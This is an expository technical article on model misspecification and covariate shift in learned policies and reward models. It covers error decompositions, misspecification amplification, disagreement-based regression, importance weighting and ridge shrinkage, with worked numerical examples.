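# Model misspecification in learned policies and reward models, and its consequences under covariate shift

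## What it means for a learned policy or reward model to be misspecified

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A reward model is a function, fitted to human judgements or behaviour, that scores how good an action or answer is. For example, a policy may steer a car or write a chatbot's reply, and a reward model may grade that reply during training. To build either one, engineers usually choose a family of candidate functions and use a training procedure to pick the member that best fits some data. The model is misspecified if the family does not contain the true function, so that even its best member is wrong for some inputs. How large the errors are depends on the inputs, and a model that is accurate on data like its training data can do much worse on other data.

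Doctors disagree about which patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, should get corticosteroids, which reduce inflammation. The policy in *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy* uses 277 clinical measurements, tracked over time, to recommend giving or withholding the drug. It learned from records of 3,051 intensive-care admissions, with deaths in intensive care as the training signal. The policy withheld the drug in 62% of patient states, compared with 52% for the physicians, but we can't check which was right because the true rule is unknown.

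A reward model for the same problem could be trained on comparisons. Experienced doctors would see two possible decisions for one patient and say which they prefer, and the model would be fitted to give preferred decisions higher scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers of language models fit a reward model to human comparisons of answers to prompts, then train a policy to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Both methods usually rely on the Bradley-Terry assumption that the probability of preferring one answer to another is a logistic (S-shaped) function of the difference in their rewards.

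### The model class and the truth

The model class is the set of functions that a training procedure can choose from. In treatment problems, the designer fixes this set beforehand. In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), it is a collection of functions that each turn a patient's recorded characteristics into a probability of treatment. The class can be very narrow, as in *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026), where the rules for hepatitis C treatment may use only a few patient variables, often fewer than ten. A neural network of fixed design is also a model class, with one function for every setting of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

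Training needs a loss $\ell(y, f(x))$, which measures how far the output $f(x)$ for input $x$ falls from the correct output $y$. The quantity of interest is the expected loss, or risk,

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(y, f(x))],$$

over the whole population. Since nobody has the whole population, the procedure minimises the average loss over $n$ recorded examples instead. Write $f^*$ for the function with the lowest risk among all functions, inside the class or out. With squared loss, as Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, point out, $f^*(x)$ is simply the average of $y$ among cases with input $x$.

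A model class is well-specified, or realizable, if it contains the true function $f^*$, and misspecified if it does not. When a policy learns from an expert, $f^*$ is the expert's rule. For a reward model, it is the score that governs people's judgements, if such a score exists. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) measures the degree of misspecification by a number $\varepsilon_\infty$ such that some member of the class lies within $\varepsilon_\infty$ of $f^*$ at every input. If $\varepsilon_\infty$ is zero, the class is well-specified.

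### Three sources of error

Let $f_{\mathcal F}$ be the best-in-class model, the member of the class with the lowest expected error on a stated distribution. Let $\hat f$ be the member that fits the training sample best, and $\tilde f$ the one that the computer actually returns, since training often stops short of the best fit. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the shortfall against the truth accordingly:

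$$R(\tilde f) - R(f^*) = \underbrace{R(f_{\mathcal F}) - R(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{R(\hat f) - R(f_{\mathcal F})}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{R(\tilde f) - R(\hat f)}_{\text{optimisation}}$$

A learned rule's excess error is the sum of approximation, estimation and optimisation error, each averaged over possible training samples. Suppose a hospital allows only rules that use a patient's age and blood pressure. Approximation error is how much worse the best such rule performs than the true one, and more patient records will not reduce it. Estimation error comes from having data on 3,051 admissions instead of all patients, and optimisation error comes from an imperfect search for the rule that best fits those data.

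Statisticians have an older way of dividing error. Imagine drawing many training samples of the same size, fitting a model to each, and averaging their predictions at every input to get $\bar f(x)$. For squared loss, the expected error of a fitted model is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f(x))^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f^*(x))^2\big]}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f^*(x)-\bar f(x))^2\big]}_{\text{bias squared}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(x)-\bar f(x))^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

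Bias is the gap between the average fitted model and the truth. Variance is how much the fitted model changes from one training sample to another. Noise is the part of the outcome that even $f^*$ cannot predict, as when two patients with identical charts fare differently. A model is underfitted when bias dominates the avoidable error. It misses a real pattern and usually does badly on the training data as well. An overfitted model's error comes mainly from variance, because it fits chance patterns in its training sample and so does worse on new cases.

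### A class without the truth, or a fit that misses it

Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, proved that the two divisions are not equivalent in general. The squared bias in the formula above equals approximation error plus estimation bias, which is the difference in risk between the average fitted model and the best-in-class model. An earlier tutorial, *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), equates the two divisions, giving "bias" as the statistician's name for approximation error and "variance" as the name for estimation error.

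Ridge regression can be biased even when its model class contains the truth. It fits a linear formula but adds a penalty, of strength $\lambda$, on large coefficients. If the truth is linear, approximation error is zero, but any positive $\lambda$ pulls the average fitted coefficients away from their true values, so all of the bias is estimation bias. Bias can also be zero when the class does not contain the truth. Brown and Ali fitted regression trees, which predict by a series of yes-or-no splits, to synthetic data, and beyond a depth of six the bias fell to zero although approximation error remained. An average of several trees need not be a tree of the permitted depth, so the average could do better than any member of the class.

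"The model is misspecified" can describe two situations. Properly, it means that the model class does not contain the true function. The phrase is also used when the class contains the true function but the fitted function differs from it, which is better called "misfit". Deliberate underfitting and overfitting can each produce a misfit even when the class is well specified.

| Mechanism | Does the class contain the truth? | Source of the error |
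|---|---|---|
| Deliberate underfitting through a penalty | It may | The penalty draws the fit away from the truth |
| Overfitting in neural networks | It may | The fit follows accidents of one sample |
| Policies kept simple so that people can read them | Usually not | The designer rules out complicated functions |
| Variables the model does not observe | Not if the true rule uses them | No function of the recorded inputs can reproduce that rule |
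| Wrong assumptions about human choice | No | The assumed link between rewards and choices is false |

The first row has an exception when a designer reduces variance by choosing a smaller model class instead of penalising a large one, because the smaller class may exclude the true function.

### Why the class usually lacks the truth

Bottou and Bousquet treat misspecification as the ordinary case, because learning from limited data works only if the family of functions is restrictive enough, and such a family is unlikely to contain the optimal function. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) applies a counting argument to reward functions for language models. Let $m$ be the number of prompts multiplied by the number of possible answers. A reward function assigns a number to every prompt-answer pair, so it is a point in a space of $m$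 dimensions. The reward functions that a model with $d$ parameters can represent form a surface of at most $d$ dimensions in that space, so when $d$ is much smaller than $m$, the model cannot represent most reward functions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, a single prompt has about $10^{94}$ possible answers of 20 pieces, while a very large network might have $10^{12}$ parameters.

In one of their small examples, three answers have true rewards 2, 3 and 1, and the policy has a single parameter $t$, so its implied scores must be $t$, $-t$ and $0$. Matching the true gap between the first and third answers requires $t = 1$, but matching the gap between the second and third requires $t = -2$, so the fit favors whichever comparison is more common in the data. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers, $t$ comes out close to 1 and the policy ranks the first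 answer above the second, even though the second has the highest true reward. Unlimited data in the same proportions would not correct this.

The counting argument shows that a reward function picked at random would almost certainly lie outside the class. Human preferences are not random, though, and have enough structure that a network may come close to them. The argument still undermines the assumption of an exact match, which many guarantees require.

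Assuming that the model class contains the truth is no safer when the truth is a person's behaviour. A doctor's decision may depend on a relative's remark, the last patient or the hour of the night, and no simple formula accounts for all of these. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives a physical example, that of humanoid robots, which cannot copy human movements exactly because their bodies differ from ours. It calls the resulting error irreducible, meaning that neither a better algorithm nor more computation can remove it while the expert's policy stays outside the learner's class.

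### Can a large enough network approximate anything?

Universal approximation theorems establish that even a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, given enough units. A well-known objection is that approximation error should therefore disappear as networks grow.

The theorems are correct, but they concern what a class can express. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, note that the classical versions do not state how large the network must be. Later results relate network size to error. For functions with $s$ bounded derivatives and $d$ inputs, the error of one standard construction shrinks roughly as $N^{-s/d}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. With $s = 2$ and ten inputs, halving the error takes 32 times as many parameters. With 277 inputs, as in the sepsis policy, it takes about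 $10^{41}$ times as many. Functions with special structure do not require this growth, and the success of large networks suggests that many real functions have such structure. It is an empirical question whether human judgement has it over every prompt.

Finite data separately limit accuracy. The classical rate for squared error in the same kind of problem is $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$, which also becomes very slow as the number of input dimensions grows. Training is another source of error. A network's average loss is generally not convex, so engineers who reach a point where the slope is zero cannot tell from that alone how far they are from the best fit. The guarantees that Jiao and colleagues review depend on assumptions about architecture, starting values, loss and data. Their analyses that control all three errors at once use a special network of parallel parts.

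The available inputs also limit what a network can do, and scaling it up does not remove this limit. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues mention human drivers who read hand gestures at a junction when the car's perception system cannot. A network that never receives the gesture cannot respond to it.

A larger network usually has lower approximation error, which leaves more of the problem to estimation and optimisation. Very large networks can also fit their training data exactly and still predict well, a phenomenon called double descent. These findings are a good reason to doubt that approximation error must be large on familiar inputs. They are much less reassuring about unfamiliar inputs, where the data hardly constrain the fit.

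### When the inputs change

Covariate shift is a change in how often each input occurs, while the correct output for each input stays the same. ("Covariate" is the statistician's word for an input variable.) In the definition that Amortila and colleagues use, the average of $y$ given $x$ is identical in training and deployment, and only the distribution of $x$ differs. The density ratio measures the change:

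$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{deploy}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)},$$

or how many times more frequent an input is in deployment than in training. Say that patients over 80 make up 10% of the training records and 40% of the patients at a new hospital. If nothing else differs, their density ratio is 4, and that of younger patients is 60/90, or about 0.67. The largest ratio, $C_\infty$, is never below 1, because an input can become rarer only if another becomes more common. If the training records contain no patients over 80 at all, it is infinite.

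Covariate shift does not include changes in the correct prediction for a given input. If bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic, a patient with the same chart now needs another drug, and a rule that was exactly right becomes wrong. The correct prediction can also change less visibly, when a disease becomes rarer. If a test is positive for 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy people, and half the patients are ill, a patient who tests positive has a 90% chance of being ill. That chance falls to about 32% when only 5% of patients are ill, even though the test works as before.

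A well-specified class contains the true function, which under pure covariate shift is the best model on both the old and new inputs. A misspecified class lacks that function, so its best model for younger patients may be a poor choice for older ones. Amortila and colleagues show that ordinary training can increase the squared error due to misspecification by a factor of up to $C_\infty$, which they call misspecification amplification.

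## How a change in inputs enlarges the error of a misspecified model

Misspecification amplification comes from a difference in which model training converges to as data accumulate. A well-specified class keeps the same best model after a shift because the true function has the lowest expected loss at every input. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, proves this for models that output probabilities. At each input, a candidate's expected loss exceeds that of the true function by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them, a nonnegative measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. With enough data, training on any population therefore finds the true function, provided that the training inputs are varied enough to tell the candidates apart.

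A misspecified class usually has no member that is best at every input, so training favours the inputs that are more common in the data. A maximum-likelihood fit picks the member that makes the recorded data most probable. Under conditions that the econometrician Halbert White set out in 1982, this fit converges to the member with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) derives the result in a few lines. When a model predicts outputs from inputs, the divergence is an average over the training inputs, so changing the training population generally changes which member of the class is best.

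Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) state in *Models as Approximations I* that the best least-squares line depends on the distribution of inputs if and only if the true average of $y$ is a nonlinear function of $x$. Their sequel, *Models as Approximations II* (2016), extends the idea to other kinds of regression by defining a fitted quantity, such as a slope, as well-specified if its value does not depend on how often each input occurs.

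Two studies can therefore fit the same model to the same variables, report different coefficients, and both be right about their own populations. A reader could notice that the studies covered different ranges if there were only one input variable. With many variables, the studies may differ in which combinations of input values occur, and Buja and colleagues warn that this can be almost impossible to diagnose from summaries of one variable at a time.

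### A line fitted to a parabola

Suppose the true rule is $y = x^2$, without noise, and the model class consists of straight lines. With unlimited training inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, least squares gives the line $x - 1/6$. Its mean squared error on that range is

$$\int_0^1 \left(x^2 - x + \tfrac{1}{6}\right)^2 dx = \tfrac{1}{180},$$

or about 0.006. If the inputs then move to the range from 1 to 2, the same line has an error of 241/180, or about 1.34. At $x = 2$ it predicts 1.83, and the correct answer is 4. A line refitted on the new range, $3x - 13/6$, brings the error back to 1/180.

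| Training inputs | Best line | Error on 0 to 1 | Error on 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | $x - 1/6$ | 1/180 | 241/180 |
| 1 to 2 | $3x - 13/6$ | 241/180 | 1/180 |
| 0 to 2 | $2x - 2/3$ | 16/180 | 16/180 |

A straight line can approximate the parabola equally well on either short range, so the 241-fold increase comes entirely from keeping the line fitted to the old inputs. If the model class also included a squared term, any three distinct training inputs would determine the parabola, and the fit would be exact on every range. Two distinct inputs would not be enough, so even a well-specified class needs varied training data.

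On a range of width $h$, the best line has an error of $h^4/180$, so halving the range divides the error by 16. Buja and colleagues make the more general point that a model is more likely to look well-specified over a narrow range, because approximations work better there. A developer who tests the line on fresh inputs between 0 and 1 will find an error of 0.006, which is too small to suggest that the model is misspecified.

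Reweighting the training data could not have recovered the right line, because the two ranges do not overlap and every training input therefore has a density ratio of zero. A developer who guessed the direction of the change could put nearly all the weight on training inputs just below 1. The fit would then approach the tangent $2x - 1$, which has an error of 1/5 on the new range. No weighting of these data can give a lower error, and 1/5 is still 36 times the error of the refitted line.

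A misspecified fit also varies more from one sample to the next because it depends on the inputs. Lines fitted to two noiseless samples of five points from the same parabola differ because the points fall in different places. Textbook standard errors treat the inputs as fixed, so they omit this variation. Buja and colleagues compared them with more robust estimates, obtained by resampling whole records, in data on homelessness from 505 census tracts in Los Angeles. For the share of industrial property, resampling raised the standard error from 0.32 to 0.58, which made an apparently clear effect doubtful. For median income, it lowered the standard error from 0.19 to 0.11, so the textbook figure can be too small or too large.

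### How large the increase can be

Amplification has a limit when the density ratio is bounded. Let $D(f)$ be the average squared distance between a function $f$ and the truth $f^*$, leaving out noise. Rewriting the deployment average as a weighted training average gives

$$D_{\text{deploy}}(\hat f) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[w(x)\,(\hat f(x) - f^*(x))^2\big] \le C_\infty \, D_{\text{train}}(\hat f),$$

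because no weight exceeds $C_\infty$. Some member of the class lies within $\varepsilon_\infty$ of the truth everywhere, so ordinary training reaches a training error of roughly $\varepsilon_\infty^2$ plus an estimation error. Amortila and colleagues combine these steps for a class of $|\mathcal F|$ functions and $n$ examples. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$D_{\text{deploy}}(\hat f) \le O\left(C_\infty\, \varepsilon_\infty^2 + C_\infty\, \frac{\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}\right),$$

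where $O(\cdot)$ hides a constant factor. The shift multiplies both parts. Its effect on estimation error is like dividing the number of examples by $C_\infty$, and a developer can make up for that by collecting more data. The part due to misspecification stays the same however large $n$ becomes.

This bound is not too pessimistic, even though the class contains a function whose error is at most $\varepsilon_\infty^2$ on any inputs. Amortila and colleagues show this with a class of only two functions. To restate their construction for a reward model that scores answers between 0 and 1, suppose that every answer deserves 0.5 on average, that 4% of the training answers are very long, and that all the answers in deployment are very long. Very long answers then have a density ratio of 25.

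| Function | Ordinary answers | Long answers | Training error | Deployment error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Good predictor | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Bad predictor | 0.5 | just under 1 | just under 0.01 | just under 0.25 |

The good predictor is off by 0.1 everywhere, so its mean squared error is 0.01 on any distribution. The bad predictor is exactly right on 96% of the training answers and off by almost 0.5 on the other 4%, so its training error is just under $0.04 \times 0.25 = 0.01$. Training on unlimited data therefore picks the bad predictor, which is the best-in-class model on the training distribution. If all the deployment answers are of the kind that made up that 4%, the good predictor is the best in class, and the bad predictor's error is about 25 times as large.

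The example depends on two coincidences. The bad predictor concentrates all of its error on the inputs that become common, and its training error is almost equal to the good predictor's. Real shifts may be much kinder. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) builds on the same analysis but keeps a term that the worst-case bound discards. If $\bar f$ is the good predictor, then

$$D_{\text{deploy}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f - f^*)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(f - \bar f)^2\big] + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f - f^*)(f - \bar f)\big],$$

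with all averages over deployment inputs. The last term is positive when the fitted function departs from $\bar f$ in the direction of $\bar f$'s own error, and negative when it departs towards the truth. For the bad predictor the three terms are about 0.01, 0.16 and 0.08, which add up to 0.25. A fitted function that gave long answers 0.5 would have terms of 0.01, 0.01 and −0.02, and no error at all. How often large amplification happens in practice is an empirical question, which Amortila and colleagues left open.

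### Disagreement-based regression

Since the class contains a good predictor, a better training procedure might find it without information about deployment, but some obvious procedures fail. One is to average functions from the class. In the reward-model example, the average with the lowest training error weights the two predictors equally and scores long answers at about 0.8, for a deployment error of 0.09. Another is to minimise the largest absolute error in the data instead of the average, which can fail when outcomes are noisy. Suppose an outcome is 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, and the candidates are constant predictions of 1/4 and 1/2. Once both outcomes have appeared, the largest absolute error is 3/4 for the correct prediction and 1/2 for the wrong one, so the procedure selects the wrong one.

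Amortila and colleagues propose disagreement-based regression, which compares functions in pairs and counts only the inputs on which the two differ substantially. For two functions $f$ and $g$, let $A_{fg}$ be the set of training examples on which their outputs differ by at least a threshold $\tau$. The comparison between them is

$$S(f, g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in A_{fg}} \big[(y_i - f(x_i))^2 - (y_i - g(x_i))^2\big].$$

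A positive $S(f, g)$ means that $f$ fits worse than $g$ where the two disagree. A candidate's score is its largest $S(f, g)$ over all $g$ in the class, and the procedure returns the candidate with the lowest score.

With $\varepsilon_\infty = 0.1$, the recommended threshold is $3\varepsilon_\infty = 0.3$. The two reward predictors differ by 0.1 on ordinary answers, so the procedure discards those answers, which are the only ones where the bad predictor fits better. The predictors differ by almost 0.4 on long answers, and the bad predictor's squared error is larger there by about 0.24. Long answers make up 4% of the data, so the bad predictor's score is about 0.0096. The procedure therefore selects the good predictor, whose score is zero because no predictor in the class fits the long answers better.

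The same reasoning works for larger classes. Where a function differs from the good predictor by at least $2\varepsilon_\infty$, it is at least $\varepsilon_\infty$ from the truth, so the good predictor is at least as accurate there. Where the difference is below the threshold of $3\varepsilon_\infty$, the function is within $4\varepsilon_\infty$ of the truth, so ignoring those inputs adds little error. This guarantees a deployment error of at most $17\varepsilon_\infty^2$, plus an estimation error that still grows with $C_\infty$ but goes to zero as data accumulate.

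The factor of 17 offsets much of the guarantee's advantage when the shift is modest. In the reward-model example, the guarantee is 0.17, while ordinary training can have an error of 0.25, although the procedure's actual error there is much lower than its guarantee. The advantage is clearer when the misspecification is small and the shift is large. With $\varepsilon_\infty = 0.01$ and a density ratio of 2,500, ordinary training can still have an error of 0.25, while the new guarantee is 0.0017. Amortila and colleagues can reduce the factor to 10 if they accept an estimation error that shrinks more slowly.

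The proof assumes a finite class, bounded outputs, a bounded density ratio and a good predictor that is close to the truth at every input. The last assumption is essential because if closeness held only on average over the training data, the class might contain only the bad predictor, and then no procedure that returns a member of the class could avoid amplification. An extension of the method tries a series of thresholds, so developers don't need to know $\varepsilon_\infty$ in advance.

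Computation is the main practical obstacle. A developer could check every pair of functions in a class of a hundred, but a neural network has far too many possible parameter settings for this. Training by small adjustments is also difficult, because an example abruptly enters or leaves the sum when a difference crosses the threshold. Amortila and colleagues say the method does not appear to be computationally tractable as it stands, so for now it shows only that the training data contain enough information to avoid amplification.

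### Weighting the training examples

A developer who knows what the deployment inputs will look like has a simpler remedy. Importance weighting multiplies each training example's loss by its density ratio. If $L(x)$ is the expected loss at input $x$, which covariate shift leaves unchanged, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{deploy}}[L(x)] = \int L(x)\, \frac{p_{\text{deploy}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}\, p_{\text{train}}(x)\, dx = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w(x)\,L(x)].$$

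The weighted training loss therefore estimates the deployment loss, and minimising it leads to the model in the class with the lowest deployment loss, even if the class is misspecified. In the reward-model example, long answers get a weight of 25 and ordinary answers a weight of zero, so the good predictor has a much lower weighted loss. For the parabola, if training covers 0 to 2 and deployment covers 1 to 2, weighting replaces the line $2x - 2/3$ with $3x - 13/6$ and cuts the deployment error from 16/180 to 1/180.

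Weighting the training data does not improve the fit in the large-sample limit when the model class contains the true function, because the unweighted fit already converges to that function. Shimodaira proved this for maximum-likelihood models in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). As the sample grows, equal weights are optimal for a correct model, while the density ratio of test to training inputs is the optimal weight for a misspecified one. With a moderate sample, the best choice lies between the two.

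Equal weights can be better because unequal ones reduce the effective number of examples, which a common rule of thumb puts at $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$. In the hospital where patients over 80 rise from 10% to 40%, their records get a weight of 4 and all others get 0.67, so a thousand records are equivalent to about 500 equally weighted ones. In the reward-model example, 10,000 comparisons would count as only 400, since the ordinary answers get zero weight. A few examples with very large weights can also dominate a fit, making it sensitive to their noise.

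A compromise is to flatten the weights by using $w(x)^\lambda$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Setting $\lambda = 0$ ignores the shift, and $\lambda = 1$ corrects for it fully. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a weight of 25 becomes 5. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, tested this by fitting a line to 150 noisy points from a curve. The training inputs were centred on 1 and the test inputs on 2, with some overlap. An intermediate $\lambda$ worked very well in the sample they plotted, but the best value varied from sample to sample.

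Covariate shift also makes it harder to choose $\lambda$. The usual method, cross-validation, holds back part of the training data and picks the setting that predicts it best, which favours accuracy on the old inputs. Sugiyama and colleagues also weighted the held-back errors by the density ratio. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average test error was 0.077 with weighted cross-validation and 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation, while the lowest error possible with any $\lambda$ averaged 0.069. These figures assume that the density ratio is known. Errors rose only slightly when they estimated it from 100 unlabelled test inputs, but the problem had only one input variable, and density ratios are much harder to estimate with hundreds of variables.

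Some recent work applies the weights to a small set of learned features instead of the raw inputs. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes how ignoring a shift that matters for the prediction biases such a model, while weighting for an irrelevant shift only increases its error. For example, if a new hospital's patients differ mainly in their postcodes, and postcodes have no bearing on treatment, weighting by postcode effectively discards useful data.

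### Networks that fit their training data perfectly

Weights affect a fit only when the model cannot match every training example exactly. Suppose two training examples have correct outputs of 1 and 2, with weights of 25 and 1. If a model must give both the same output $a$, minimising $25(a-1)^2 + (a-2)^2$ gives $a \approx 1.04$, compared with 1.5 for equal weights. A model that can give each example its own output, as large neural networks often can, fits both exactly whatever the weights.

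In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), Byrd and Lipton tested importance weighting across several tasks, datasets and network designs, with weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a clear effect early in training, but it faded as training continued, and for most ratios the result became indistinguishable from an unweighted network's. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the effect. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not, although it often serves the same purpose.

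When a linear model has more parameters than examples, each step of gradient descent (training by repeated small steps that reduce the loss) changes the parameters by a combination of the training inputs. Weighting the examples changes that combination. But if the parameters start at zero, only one solution built from the training inputs fits every example exactly, so weighted and unweighted training reach the same solution if both fit the examples exactly. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, credit Zhai and colleagues (2022) with the more general result that reweighted and ordinary training of such models converge to the same estimator.

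Classification needs a slightly different argument, because the usual loss keeps falling after every example is on the correct side of the boundary. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, use the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training examples, to explain why the weights lose their effect during training. When a straight boundary can separate the classes, long training moves it towards the position with the largest margin, which depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights.

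Later experiments have added little to these findings. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) again found that weighting had an effect early in training that later faded, both on synthetic data and in sorting small photographs into two classes. Its three covariate-shift experiments showed little difference in test accuracy, but this is weak evidence because the paper suggests that its datasets may have been unsuitable for the question. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside a network, also partly restores the effect. The strength of the correction therefore depends on more than the density ratio, and a developer who relies on weights also has to tune the penalty and the length of training.

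A model class can fit the training data perfectly without containing the truth, so a perfect fit does not show that importance weights are unnecessary. A polynomial of degree nine can pass through any ten points with different inputs, whatever rule produced them, and still be badly wrong elsewhere. Similarly, a network may be misspecified for the population even when it can fit every point in its finite sample without trading error at one point against error at another. Weights should keep more of their influence where a perfect fit is impossible. For instance, if two people judge the same pair of answers differently, no reward model can match both judgments, so importance weighting may still be of some use for reward models.

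### Slightly wrong features in reinforcement learning

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms fit a value function, which predicts the total future reward from taking a given action in a given situation. In the linear version, a list of $d$ numbers, called features, describes each pair of situation and action, and the predicted value is a weighted sum of these features. Suppose the best such sum is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value for every pair. Ideally, the learned policy's total reward would then fall short of the best achievable by only about $\varepsilon$.

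Results from 2020 by Du and colleagues and by Lattimore and colleagues rule this out in general. As Amortila and colleagues summarise them, an efficient algorithm can be unable to reduce its shortfall below about $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. Reducing it to $d^{1/2-\zeta}\varepsilon$, for any positive $\zeta$, may take at least $\exp(d^{2\zeta})$ samples. With 10,000 features, and ignoring constants, reducing the shortfall from $100\varepsilon$ to $10\varepsilon$ would take around $10^{43}$ samples.

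These are worst cases, and whether they apply to learning from a fixed dataset depends on how well the data cover what the policy will do. Amortila and colleagues distinguish two coverage conditions. The weaker one limits only how much certain prediction errors can grow between the dataset and the situations a new policy reaches, and under it a shortfall proportional to the square root of the growth factor is unavoidable. The stronger one bounds the density ratio for every situation and action that any candidate policy would reach. Under this condition, disagreement-based regression removes the amplification, but the guarantee for the standard algorithm still contains the square root of the density ratio, which is a factor of 5 when the ratio is 25. The modified algorithm still faces the computational obstacle because it has to solve the same kind of pairwise problem.

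## Underfitting accepted in order to reduce variance

Designers often make a model underfit on purpose because, with limited data, this can reduce variance by more than it adds bias. Duarte and colleagues describe several ways to do this. An L2 penalty adds the squared parameters to the loss and keeps them all small, while an L1 penalty adds their absolute values and tends to set some of them to zero. Either penalty amounts to a prior belief that the parameters are probably small. Early stopping ends training when the error on held-out data stops falling. A designer can also choose a smaller model or fit one rule to several pooled groups of people.

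### The best shrinkage factor

Suppose a researcher measures the effect of a treatment $n$ times. The true effect is $t$ and each measurement has noise variance $s^2$, so the average $\bar y$ has variance $s^2/n$. The researcher then multiplies the average by a factor $c$ between 0 and 1, which is called shrinkage. The expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(c\bar y - t)^2\big] = (1-c)^2 t^2 + c^2\,\frac{s^2}{n},$$

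where the first term is squared bias and the second is variance. Setting the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives $c\,s^2/n = (1-c)\,t^2$, and therefore

$$c = \frac{t^2}{t^2 + s^2/n}.$$

The error at this value is $c\,s^2/n$, which is lower than the plain average's $s^2/n$ whenever there is noise. A little shrinkage always helps because lowering $c$ from 1 to 0.99 cuts the variance by about 2% and adds a squared bias of only $0.0001\,t^2$. The formula depends on the true effect, which nobody knows, so designers have to estimate how much to shrink.

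### Two groups of different sizes

Suppose the true effect is 1 in each of two groups, the noise variance is 4, and a researcher has 100 observations from one group and 4 from the other.

| | Best factor | Error with shrinkage | Error without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group with 100 observations | 0.96 | 0.038 | 0.04 |
| Group with 4 observations | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Average in the training mix | | 0.056 | 0.077 |
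| Average if the groups are equally common | | 0.27 | 0.52 |

If the groups become equally common, the average error rises almost fivefold, although neither estimate has changed. The class contains the truth here because it allows any number for each group. A test on new people from the training population would give an average error of 0.056, which does not show that the error in the small group is 0.5.

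The underlying cause is scarce data, not shrinkage. With 400 observations from the small group, the best shrinkage factor would be 0.99 and the error about 0.01. With the data available, shrinkage is still the better choice for that group, because its error would be 1.0 without it.

But a lower squared error doesn't guarantee better decisions. Suppose a policy gives the treatment only if the estimated effect exceeds 0.6, and the noise is normally distributed. The small group's shrunken estimate averages 0.5, so the policy would wrongly withhold the treatment from that group 58% of the time, compared with 34% using the unshrunken estimate.

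Pooling works even better than shrinkage in this example because the two groups have the same true effect. The average of all 104 observations has an error of 0.038 in either group. But if the small group's true effect were −1, the pooled estimate would average 0.92, and its squared error in that group would be about 3.7. The small group's four noisy observations provide only weak evidence about which case holds.

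### A penalty tuned for the old population

Ridge regression adds a single penalty, $\Lambda$ times the sum of the squared group estimates, to the total squared error. This shrinks each group's estimate to $n/(n+\Lambda)$ times its average. This factor is best when $\Lambda = s^2/t^2$, which is 4 for both groups, so the same penalty is best however common each group becomes.

Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, prove more generally that if the true effects are random and equally large on average in every direction, the best ridge penalty does not depend on the test inputs, so tuning on the training population still finds it. They add that this condition is generally unrealistic.

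The result changes if the effects differ in size. If the true effect is 2 in the large group and 0.5 in the small one, the ideal penalties are 1 and 16.

| Penalty | Error, large group | Error, small group | Average, training mix | Average, equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 (best for the training mix) | 0.042 | 0.32 | 0.053 | 0.18 |
| 9.5 (best for the equal mix) | 0.063 | 0.21 | 0.069 | 0.14 |

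Held-out data from the training population contain 25 people from the large group for every one from the small group, so tuning selects a penalty near 3.8. Once the groups are equally common, raising the penalty to 9.5 would reduce the error by about a quarter. Tuning on more held-out data from the training population would still select a penalty near 3.8.

A shift can also lower the best penalty. When Patil and colleagues used ridge regression to predict the value of handwritten digits, the best penalty was 1.03 with every digit in the test set, 0.48 without the fours, zero without the threes and fours, and −0.48 without the twos, threes and fours. A negative penalty makes the coefficients larger. It can help when a model has more parameters than examples, because such a model already shrinks its estimates without any penalty, sometimes too much.

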